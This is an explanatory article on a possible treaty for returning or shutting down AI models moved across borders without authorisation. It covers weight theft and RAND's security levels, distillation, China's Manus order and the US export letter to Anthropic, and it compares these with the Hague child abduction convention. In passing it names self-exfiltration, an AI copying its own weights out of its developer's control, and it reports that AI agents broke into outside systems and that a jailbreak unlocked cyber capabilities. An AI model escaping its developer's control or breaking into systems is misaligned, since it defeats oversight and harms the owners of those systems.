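# International treaties for returning or shutting down AI systems moved across borders without authorisation

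## What moving an AI model without authorisation means

Under an international treaty for returning or shutting down AI systems, states would agree on what to do about advanced AI models that have crossed a border without permission. A state that found such a model on its territory would have to send it back, undo the transfer, or switch it off. The country that the model came from, and that asks for action, is the state of origin. The country where the model or a copy of it is now located is the host state.

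No treaty provides for returning or shutting down AI systems moved across borders without authorisation. Nobody appears to have published a draft devoted to the subject either, though there are broader draft treaties on AI. Two government orders in 2026, one concerning the company Manus and the other the American developer Anthropic, extended to AI systems abroad, but such orders do not oblige other states to help carry them out. Any account of how a treaty duty would work must therefore be inferred from the treaties under which states send back children and goods, from what engineers can do to recognise and delete a model, and from the powers national authorities already have.

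### Weights and hosted access

A model of this kind is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training runs huge quantities of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. When training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target a model's weights file before a developer's other assets. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took thousands of years of processor time by RAND's estimate, spread over many machines, and reportedly cost $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. A rival who steals the file avoids that expense and doesn't need the training data or the unpublished refinements used in training. They need only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the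 layout that the weights fit into. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is a small piece of information that many engineers have to know, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

Anyone who has a model's weights and the hardware to run them has the model. The weights of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, fill terabytes of storage, and a file that size needs powerful hardware to run at a useful speed.

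Most people use such a model through the developer's service, without access to the weights. They send a question to the developer's servers, which run the model and return an answer. Programmers do the same through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send the questions. The developer can therefore monitor traffic, refuse a request or close an account. RAND treats on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently, as a distinct environment with its own security needs. A thief with stolen weights also runs the model independently, but without a contract with the developer. The Greek news site Newsit explained that the holder of a stolen model can use it without the safety restrictions that the company applies when it offers the model to the public.

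This difference largely determines what a treaty would be for. If someone in another country abuses a hosted model, the developer can cut off that person's access without a foreign government's help. If the weights are on a server in that country, the developer cannot shut the model down itself and needs help from someone with power over the server. Almost none of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies once a model is public, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise starts from the premise that publication ends the developer's control.

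### Routes across a border

A model, or what it can do, may leave a country without permission in several ways:

- An outsider breaks in, over a network or through the door, and copies the weights.
- An employee or contractor with access copies them and takes or sends them abroad.
- A company that holds the weights lawfully sends them to a foreign recipient without the licence that its country's export controls require.
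- A company moves its staff, its models and its ownership to another country without the approval that its home government demands.
- An AI system copies its own weights out of its developer's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration.
- A rival abroad trains a new model on the outputs of a hosted one, a technique called distillation, and never touches the weights.

The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about many kinds of attack, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. American senators raised the same concern in April 2026 in letters to nine companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they asked how each company vets and monitors staff in privileged roles, and how many of the Chinese nationals it employs have direct or indirect access to weights.

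Public accusations so far mostly concern distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, a figure that Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) repeated. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual in any single account. The same month, OpenAI told members of Congress that it had seen signs of continuing distillation attempts by DeepSeek.

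Distillation is also an ordinary engineering technique. Two committee chairmen accepted that it can be legitimate, but objected to distillation through fake accounts, proxy networks, evasion of access restrictions or breach of a company's terms (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). By November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had concluded, in a joint report, that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. That is the view of legislators who regard China as a rival. Even if they are right, a distilled model is a new set of numbers that the original model's developer never owned, so it is unclear what a duty to "return" would apply to.

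Know-how is even more elusive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND work on weights, looks at the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. These techniques are found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and they can be very valuable. Because of better algorithms, the computing power needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An engineer who takes a job abroad can bring some of these techniques along without taking any files. Weights, by contrast, are a discrete digital object that a developer can keep in one place. A treaty on return would therefore probably have to deal mainly with weights.

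### Return, reversion and shutdown

The promise in such a treaty could take three forms, and they ask quite different things of the host state.

Return means handing the model back to its rightful holder and deleting every copy left behind. Suppose an engineer copies a model from a developer in one country and carries the drives to another. The authorities there seize the drives, give them to the developer, and delete any copies the engineer made on local servers. The deletion matters more than the handover, since the developer very probably still has the original.

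Reversion means restoring ownership, control and access to what they were before the move. For example, a start-up might relocate and sell itself to a foreign buyer without the approval its home government requires. Under reversion, the buyer would give up its shares and its access to the model, and the earlier owners would regain control. Reversion mainly concerns who controls the company, so the weights may not need to move.

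Shutdown means stopping a model from running and preventing anyone from running it again. If an AI system copied itself onto rented servers abroad, the data centre's operator would halt it on the authorities' orders and erase the weights. The state of origin might not want that copy back. Shutdown could also be useful when two companies dispute who owns a model, because the host state could stop the model first and leave the question of ownership for later.

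### How exposed the weights are

A treaty of this kind would matter more if model weights were easy to take. The usual measure of how easy they are to take is the set of five security levels in RAND's 2024 report. Each level describes the attackers that a developer's defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try every door at random | Multifactor login, a log of who had access |
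| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only and never on personal devices, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
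| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced network isolation, and some measures that were not yet feasible in 2024 |

With the hardware limit at level 4, the size of the file helps the defender. If the storage system could send out only one megabyte a second, for example, a thief would need about 23 days to extract two terabytes, and someone might well notice.

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security staff and employees of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on how feasible it is for each of five classes of attacker. They generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. Eight methods are probably out of reach for crime syndicates, insiders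 and weaker attackers, but feasible for states. According to RAND's announcement of the study, an amateur has less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has more than an 80 per cent chance. Both estimates assume that the victim is an ordinary technology company with basic defences.

RAND designed the levels as guidelines, not as a compliance regime, and the experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what criminals can do. Placing a company at level 3 is therefore an informed opinion.

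On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported one such opinion, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3. Reuters, in an account that Daily Sabah carried, could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. The Free Press Journal (2026) quoted Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

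Anthropic's own admission is perhaps better evidence than the anonymous sources. According to The Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the level required. The admission about insiders is consistent with a rating slightly below level 3, which covers them. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it has several layers of protection and uses AI in them. None of this shows that anyone has stolen a model. As the Greek business site newmoney pointed out, the rating concerns how well the defences would hold.

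Stronger defences could slow the companies' own research, a problem that money alone does not solve. Rosen listed isolation from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees. RAND had recommended several less demanding steps in 2024, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. It judged them feasible within a year and found that none was in wide use at the time.

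At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their models' weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper, a Reuters reporter, saw the letters. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her story, says that many cases of distillation have been reported but that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their own AI agents broke into outside systems. Those break-ins are alarming, but they are different from a model moving its own weights without authorisation.

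The small number of known thefts should give little comfort. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of the attacks they know about by the best-resourced state groups, and most advanced intruders stay hidden for years before anyone finds them. Among the leaks that did become public, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Once a model is on the open internet, there is no single host state to ask for its return.

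If the December assessment is right, it also affects whom a treaty could help. Defences at level 3 should stop most criminals and many insiders, so the thieves most likely to succeed are intelligence services working for a government. The host state asked to return the model would then be the state that ordered the theft. A duty to return looks far more workable where a private person has taken the weights and the host state has no stake in keeping them.

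## Two government orders of 2026 that reached AI systems abroad

In April 2026 China ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its models, and within hours Anthropic switched them off for all users worldwide. Neither government relied on a treaty. Each put pressure on people or companies already within its power, and China got something close to a return while the United States got something close to a shutdown.

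### How Manus left China

Xiao Hong and others founded Manus in Beijing in 2022. Its engineers developed its main product in Beijing and Wuhan, according to Lv, in *China Orders Meta to Unwind USD2 Billion Takeover of AI Startup Manus*, a report for the Chinese news service Yicai. The product is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks such as online research or writing software. Manus had no frontier model weights of its own. It built a framework that runs on existing Western language models, according to KSL's *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters story. Therefore, only code, know-how and staff left China.

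In the spring of 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. The company announced in June that it would move its headquarters to Singapore. The next month, Lv reports, it moved about 40 of its 120 key technical staff there, laid off the rest and blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Manus never sought Chinese approval for the move. By re-incorporating in Singapore, its parent company, Butterfly Effect, got around both American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms and Chinese rules on sending intellectual property and capital abroad.

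Meta completed the purchase on 29 December 2025, for a reported $2 billion or more. On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it and other departments would check whether the deal complied with the laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026).

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Liu Anbang, a partner at DeHeng Law Offices, told Lv that the central question was whether Manus's core technology fell under that catalogue, particularly its entries on information processing. Liu explained that a company can export algorithms and agent components without sending a file abroad, by relocating staff, sharing code or moving the business. Xia Bikang, of the law firm Yenlex Partners, thought that Manus might already have breached the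 export rules when it moved its headquarters, and that Meta's purchase only drew attention to the move.

It is less clear whether the catalogue covered agents at the time. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was considering adding agent technology to the next edition to close a gap in the law. *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, from the Portuguese broadcaster RTP, relayed the report. A draft followed in October and covered both large language models and agents. If Beijing had to add agents in 2026, Manus may not have needed an export licence for everything it took out of China in 2025. No Chinese authority appears to have published a finding on whether it did.

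### The order and the unwinding

In March 2026 Chinese regulators summoned Xiao, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to Beijing for talks. The authorities then barred both men from leaving the country, five sources told Reuters. Work continued in Singapore, where Manus staff had already moved into Meta's offices.

The order came on 27 April from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning body. Its office for the security review of foreign investments prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required "the parties involved" to withdraw from the deal. Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione* notes that the commission didn't name Meta and published no detailed explanation. Meta responded that the transaction had complied fully with applicable law.

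The commerce ministry's initial concerns included export rules, but the order was a decision about investment. That was probably convenient for officials, because an investment order could undo the sale of the whole company. To enforce an export rule, they would have had to identify which technology needed a licence and show that it had left China.

Besides a change of shareholders, Beijing reportedly wanted Meta to restore all Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from its own systems. It gave Meta several weeks to do this, with possible penalties if it failed, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, which relays *The Wall Street Journal*. By then Meta had integrated the technology, including into its advertising systems, and the investors who sold had received their money.

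Meta first separated the two companies' systems. From the start of June, it barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus tools on internal projects. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, relays Bloomberg's account of an internal memo in which Meta told staff to move existing Manus projects onto Meta's systems and start no new ones, which it described as "sunsetting" Manus. At the time, Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

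On 11 August Manus told its users that it would soon be independent again and that, to satisfy regulators in certain jurisdictions, it had to delete data that some of them had generated since the day Meta bought the company. According to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), users could back up their data on 23 August, Manus would delete it over that day and the next, and users could restore it on 25 August. The aim may have been to clear out whatever Manus had stored during Meta's ownership and start again on separate systems, though neither company has given that explanation. The notice concerned only customers' data and did not cover the code inside Meta.

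### What became of Manus

Manus formally resumed independent operations under its founding team on 1 September, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times. Its present ownership is only partly public. Under the plan that RTP relayed in August, management and most of the former investors, including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, would buy the company back for about the $2 billion that Meta had paid. Benchmark would not take part, and Tencent would take over most of Benchmark's stake and become the largest shareholder, though with a minority holding.

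On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also taking part (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026); the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The new investment must have changed the shareholdings again. When Manus announced its return to independence, it did not disclose its shareholdings or how it had separated its intellectual property from Meta's, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司*).

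There also seems to be no public account of anyone checking that Meta removed the integrated technology. Meta's firewall and its memo to staff stopped people from using Manus, but neither would have deleted code. Chinese regulators may have privately demanded evidence before they accepted the separation. If they did, outsiders don't know what they asked for or how they could have verified it on servers run by a company in California.

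Manus remains in Singapore with more than a hundred staff, and the authorities have lifted the exit bans on Xiao and Ji, according to *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*, a column in the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报. The company is now developing a product for the Chinese market, and Xiao has set up a new company in Beijing that he owns outright.

### The Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic

Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The letter covered two models: Claude Fable 5, which was on general release, and Claude Mythos 5, a more advanced model focused on cybersecurity. Anthropic described it as an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Strictly, the Commerce Department had required Anthropic to get a licence before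 any export, re-export or transfer of the two models to a foreign person anywhere. Because the requirement applied at once and Anthropic had no licence, it had the effect of a ban.

Commerce can privately inform a company by letter that a particular transaction needs a licence. Lawyers call these "is-informed" letters, and Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the method as familiar but its breadth in this case as unprecedented, because the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

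Lawyers at Mayer Brown set out the order's two legal grounds in an analysis on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a provision of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the act. It lets officials require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

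The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. An American company had told senior officials that researchers could use it to access the models' full cyber capabilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and common to other models.

Nobody had moved a model unlawfully. According to Just Security, no export control had applied to access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before that Friday. The government was reportedly concerned about what people could do with the models through Anthropic's own service. The case is relevant here because of how the shutdown worked, and because it is a rare public example of a government forcing a frontier model out of use in other countries.

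The rule was about foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it had no reliable way of telling which users were foreign, and the letter gave it no time to build one. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the rule also covered foreigners living in the United States. The company also asked Amazon's cloud service, which offered the models to its own customers, to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

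On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that it could supply the model to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the controls on Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day with tighter safeguards. According to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026), it would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8.

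The US government also obtained a restriction without sending a letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

### Is access to a model an export?

The legal dispute over the letter matters for any treaty because states would have to agree on what counts as a model crossing a border. A user in Paris who sends Fable 5 a question receives text, not the weights.

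Commerce treated that kind of access as a "release" of controlled technology. Under American export law's doctrine of deemed exports, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. But the department's export bureau had advised companies in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export, so long as the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's lawyers add on Mondaq that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access. Congress would have had little reason to consider the bill if the bureau already had that power.

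An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether Commerce could have relied on the model's answers. Each answer plainly reaches the user, so it would count as a release. However, the letter named the two models, not particular answers, and the bureau has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

Calling the model itself "technology" is also a problem because the 2018 act defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, and Commerce never identified what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for. A short-lived American rule of 2025 had explicitly listed model weights as the controlled item.

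*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export lawyer Loveless, makes the case for the government. Export controls have long covered intangible software and technology, and they exist to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as a frontier model. If officials believed that a jailbreak could put cyber weapons in foreign hands, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it assumes that access is an export, which is the point in dispute. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible and the facts murky, which seems fair, but the government was departing from advice on remote access that companies had relied on for years. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that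 it exceeded the department's powers.

China's draft catalogue of October 2026 sets a different limit. Companies could keep offering foreigners access through an API, a web application or a software subscription, even if the service runs on a restricted model. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) cites a post by an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster for this, so the final text could differ. A treaty on return would fit the Chinese draft better than the American letter, because if a foreigner has only used a hosted model, there is no copy abroad for the host state to send back or delete.

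### Where the pressure worked and where it stopped

The seller had its headquarters in Singapore and the buyer in California, and Reuters observed on the day of the order that it was unclear how China could annul such a deal in practice. China's most obvious leverage was that the seller's chief executive and chief scientist were in China and could not leave. The *Financial Times* reported plans to lift their exit bans only once the company was giving up the sale, which suggests that the bans were part of the bargain. Meta also faced the threat of penalties, and several former Asian investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, were willing to help unwind the deal.

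The United States' task was much simpler than China's because Anthropic is an American company that controlled the service and could turn the models off without asking anyone abroad. Anthropic complied within hours, while China needed about four months to remove Manus from Meta's control.

Both orders left a good deal out of reach. Meta's engineers had worked with Manus's technology for about five months before the firewall went up, and they kept whatever they had learned. China ended American ownership but did not bring the Singapore operation back to China, so in the terms used for a treaty this was a reversion rather than a return. The American letter could not have stopped a stolen copy from running on a server abroad.

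A letter to Anthropic also could not affect comparable models from other developers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, with the weights due for public release that month. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, finished it in six or seven. Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, but no one could recall it once its weights were public.

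Neither government is known to have needed another state's help, so the two cases are limited evidence about how a treaty would work. If Meta had refused and the founders had stayed in Singapore, Beijing would have had to ask Singapore or Washington to act. Washington would have had little apparent reason to force an American company to give up a purchase that it considered lawful. Judging from these events, a treaty would be most useful in that situation, which is also when a host state would be most tempted to refuse.

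### Objections to the orders

Critics of the Manus order worried about predictability. Investors in Chinese AI companies warned that orders like it could scare away foreign backers, according to The Decoder. Carl Li, a partner at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, wrote that regulators now look beyond where a company is incorporated, and may also consider where its technology began, where its founders live and how it moved offshore. Ben Chester Cheong, a lecturer at the Singapore University of Social Sciences, expected Chinese start-ups to keep moving to Singapore but thought they might have to prove that they had really moved their management, research and data. Chinese officials answered that they had reviewed the deal according to law. Without published reasons, other companies can't easily check that claim or learn what they must do differently.

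The American order drew a wider range of complaints, many of them from people who accept that frontier models can be dangerous. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the American think tank R Street, argued that all software has flaws that need patching, and asked whether the government could now shut down a model whenever somebody reported one. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. CEPA, another think tank, objected that the cutoff hurt people who defend computer networks. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" available, and pointed out that the White House had chosen a voluntary system of pre-release review only ten days earlier.

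Allies were unhappy too. The letter at first made no exception for them, and their businesses and public bodies lost the models without warning. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president said publicly that European governments could not build on systems that someone might switch off overnight. Leaders of the Group of Seven reportedly discussed a way for vetted allies to regain access.

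*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) proposes limits on Washington's power to cut allies off from American technology. Washington would act only on listed grounds, including the theft of model weights. It would normally state its legal authority and give the partner notice and a chance to fix the problem, with a faster track for emergencies. It would choose the narrowest measure that meets the concern and keep essential services such as health care running. A treaty on returning or shutting down models could borrow most of these rules for requests between states. A request to shut down one stolen copy should also be easier to defend than the June letter, because it would not cut off any lawful user of the original.

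## How the 1980 child abduction convention secures a return

Parents routinely ask foreign courts to return children under the *Convention on the Civil Aspects of International Child Abduction* (1980), whereas neither China nor the United States had to ask a foreign court to return anything in 2026. States negotiated the treaty at the Hague Conference on Private International Law, an intergovernmental body that drafts rules for cross-border private disputes. In *Global Report*, a statistical study for the Conference, Lowe and Stephens (2024) counted 2,191 requests for a child's return in 2021 and 103 parties to the treaty by September 2023.

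Before the Convention, a parent who expected to lose a custody battle at home could take the child abroad and try a friendlier court. In January 1976 a Canadian expert proposed a treaty against this "legal kidnapping". The Convention that followed aims to return the child quickly to the country where he or she lived, and the courts there decide who should bring up the child. It doesn't punish the parent who took the child.

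### Wrongful removal and wrongful retention

Under Article 3, moving a child is wrongful if two conditions are met. The move must breach someone's rights of custody under the law of the country where the child was habitually resident immediately beforehand. That person must also have been exercising those rights at the time, or have been prevented from doing so only by the move. Custody rights can come from a statute, a court or official decision, or a legally binding agreement, and they include the right to decide where the child lives. A father who shares custody by law can therefore object to a move even if no court has ruled on custody.

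A removal is wrongful when one parent takes the child abroad in breach of the other's rights. In a wrongful retention, the trip is lawful but the parent then fails to return the child. In May 2026 a couple took their baby daughter from Norway to England for a visit that was due to end on 22 June. Their relationship broke down and the mother went home alone, while the father stayed in England with the baby. Both parents accepted in court that he had wrongfully retained the baby, according to Solicitors Journal's *Re MG (A Child)*.

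The Convention does not define habitual residence, so judges must look at where the child's life was actually based. Valeriia Odintsova, a lawyer interviewed for UNN's *"Parental abduction" or rescue from war*, says registration and citizenship alone do not settle the question. Nearly two million Ukrainian children have gone abroad because of the war, many with their mothers and with their fathers' consent. If the parents agreed on a temporary stay, keeping the child abroad after it ends may be wrongful. If they never agreed on an end date, the child may acquire a new habitual residence before anyone objects, and the Convention would then no longer require a return to Ukraine.

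The law of the country where the child habitually lived immediately before the move defines the custody rights, and that country's courts usually hear the custody case. A parent cannot change which country that is simply by taking the child across a border.

The Convention covers children under 16 and applies only between states that are parties to it. If a state joined later, each existing party must also accept it before the Convention applies between the two.

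### From the application to the journey home

Article 6 requires every party to name a central authority, an office that sends and receives requests. A parent whose child is missing can apply to the central authority at home. The application identifies the child and the adults involved, and includes the parent's grounds for claiming a return and any information about where the child is. The office forwards it to its counterpart in the country where the child is. Parents may also apply directly to a court there.

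Article 7 requires the receiving authority, either itself or through other bodies, to try to find the child, prevent further harm through provisional measures, and seek a voluntary return. If the parents can't agree, it must start court proceedings or help the applicant to start them. It must also help to arrange a safe journey. It may reject an application that plainly fails to meet the Convention's requirements. It can't charge the applicant for its own work.

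The court then decides whether to order a return. Article 11 requires it to act expeditiously. If it has not decided within six weeks, the applicant or the central authority may demand a statement of the reasons for the delay, but the Convention sets no other consequence. The European Union has a firmer rule for all its members except Denmark. Since August 2022, it has allowed six weeks for the first court and another six for an appeal, unless the circumstances are exceptional.

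Article 16 stops the parent who took the child from using the waiting time to win custody locally. Once the authorities in the host country have notice of a wrongful removal or retention, they may not decide custody unless the court has ruled out a return or nobody has applied for one within a reasonable time. A local custody order is not enough by itself to block a return.

A return order sends the child back to a country, not necessarily into the care of the parent who applied. The father in the Norwegian case told the court he would travel with his baby daughter if it ordered her back. The mother proposed that the baby travel with her alone, but the judge would not take the child from a father who was willing to go. The mother offered up to £3,200 for about two months' accommodation, and her parents added more.

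In this case, the father cooperated and there was a budget for the return. When a parent refuses to comply, the host country has to use its own police, bailiffs and courts, because the Convention has no rules on how to enforce a return order.

### When a court may refuse

Under Article 12, if less than a year has passed between the wrongful act and the start of court proceedings, the court must order the child's return at once unless another exception applies. After a year, it must still order a return unless the child has settled in the new environment. An applicant can lose the benefit of the one-year rule if a central authority is slow before proceedings start, but not if the judge is slow afterwards.

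Article 13 allows a court to refuse return if the applicant was not exercising custody rights, or agreed to the move beforehand or accepted it afterwards. A court may also refuse if there is a grave risk that return would harm the child physically or psychologically, or otherwise place the child in an intolerable situation. The person opposing return has to prove these grounds. A court may also refuse if the child objects and is old and mature enough, though the convention sets no fixed age. Article 20 adds a rare ground for refusal, that return would violate the host country's fundamental principles on human rights.

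In most of these situations the judge may refuse to return the child but can still order the return. British courts also set a high threshold for grave risk. *Case Update* (2026), by the Scottish law firm Brodies, explains that either a substantial risk of less serious harm or a lower risk of serious harm can meet this threshold.

### What happened to the applications

*Global Trends in the Operation of the 1980 Hague Abduction Convention* (Lowe and Stephens, 2025) is the fifth study in a series and covers applications made in 2021. Lowe and Stephens received data from 77 of the 101 states that were then parties, and they estimate that this covers 95 per cent of the applications made to central authorities that year. They followed each case until June 2023.

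Of the 2,106 applications with a known outcome, 39 per cent ended in return (16 per cent by agreement and 23 per cent by court order). Courts refused 13 per cent. Another 11 per cent were still pending and 10 per cent had been withdrawn. Other outcomes included the parents agreeing that the child would stay (6 per cent) and the applicant no longer pursuing the case (8 per cent).

| Year of the applications | Share ending in return | Share of court decisions ordering return | Average days to a court-ordered return |
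|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 50% | 74% | 107 |
| 2003 | 51% | 66% | 125 |
| 2008 | 46% | 61% | 166 |
| 2015 | 45% | 65% | 158 |
| 2021 | 39% | 59% | 197 |

The apparently poor trend may partly reflect changes in which states were counted. Only 39 states answered the first survey, and states that joined later may have less experience. The pandemic also restricted travel and courts in 2021. A low return rate does not necessarily mean that the Convention failed, since an agreement that the child will stay or a justified refusal to order a return is also a legitimate result. However, the 39 per cent figure counts agreements and orders to return, and some children subject to an order never travel.

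The average case took 207 days from the day the central authority received it. Central authorities needed 80 days on average to get a case to court, and the courts took a further 152, more than three times the six weeks in Article 11. Some central authorities were much faster. Austria's took four days on average and Montenegro's took one, while the American authority took 156.

Appeals account for some of the time these cases take. Parents appealed in 42 per cent of the cases that went to court, up from 24 per cent in 2008. Where Lowe and Stephens knew both results, 81 per cent of appealed cases ended as the first court had decided, so most appeals delayed the outcome without changing it. Voluntary returns with recorded timings took 130 days on average, and half took 90 days or less.

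### How the United States names countries that don't comply

The Convention has no tribunal to hear complaints against a state and no penalty for ignoring a return order. The United States adds its own pressure through a 2014 law that requires the Secretary of State to review other countries' conduct by 30 April each year and to report any with a "pattern of noncompliance", according to the text on Counsel Stack. Under the definition on the government's publishing site GovInfo, one sign of such a pattern is that 30 per cent or more of a country's abduction cases are unresolved.

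The State Department's *Annual Report to Congress on International Child Abduction* (2026) cites 14 countries for their conduct in 2025. Ten are treaty partners: Argentina, the Bahamas, Belize, Brazil, Ecuador, Honduras, South Korea, Peru, Poland and Serbia. The department cites the other four, Egypt, India, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, for failing to help resolve cases.

A court order may not be enough to get a child returned. In 2025 South Korean authorities failed for the seventh time to enforce a return order from a South Korean court, in a case open since 2019. Peruvian courts ordered a return in 2023, but the authorities still had not found the children more than two years later. According to the department, both countries generally enforce such orders only if the parent who took the child complies voluntarily.

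A country can be cited over very few cases. Poland's 17 per cent of unresolved cases was a single case, though it had been unresolved for five years. The 30 per cent test can also miss a failing system, because a treaty partner's case counts as unresolved only once it has spent more than 12 months before the court or other authority that decides returns. The Bahamas had no unresolved cases by this measure, largely because its central authority was so slow to bring any to court, but the department still cited the country.

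The list is open to criticism because the United States is judging disputes in which it represents one side's parents, and because its own central authority was among the slowest in 2021. The report is still useful because, unlike the Conference's averages, it gives reasons and describes individual failures.

After the United States cites a country, the American embassy there delivers a formal protest. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Specific Actions Taken Against Countries* also lists meetings with ministers, diplomatic notes and training for judges. The 2014 law permits stronger steps, including suspending aid, but the report records none. By May 2026 the United States had cited Brazil 21 times in a row. That month, American officials told Brazil and Argentina that Washington was considering additional measures.

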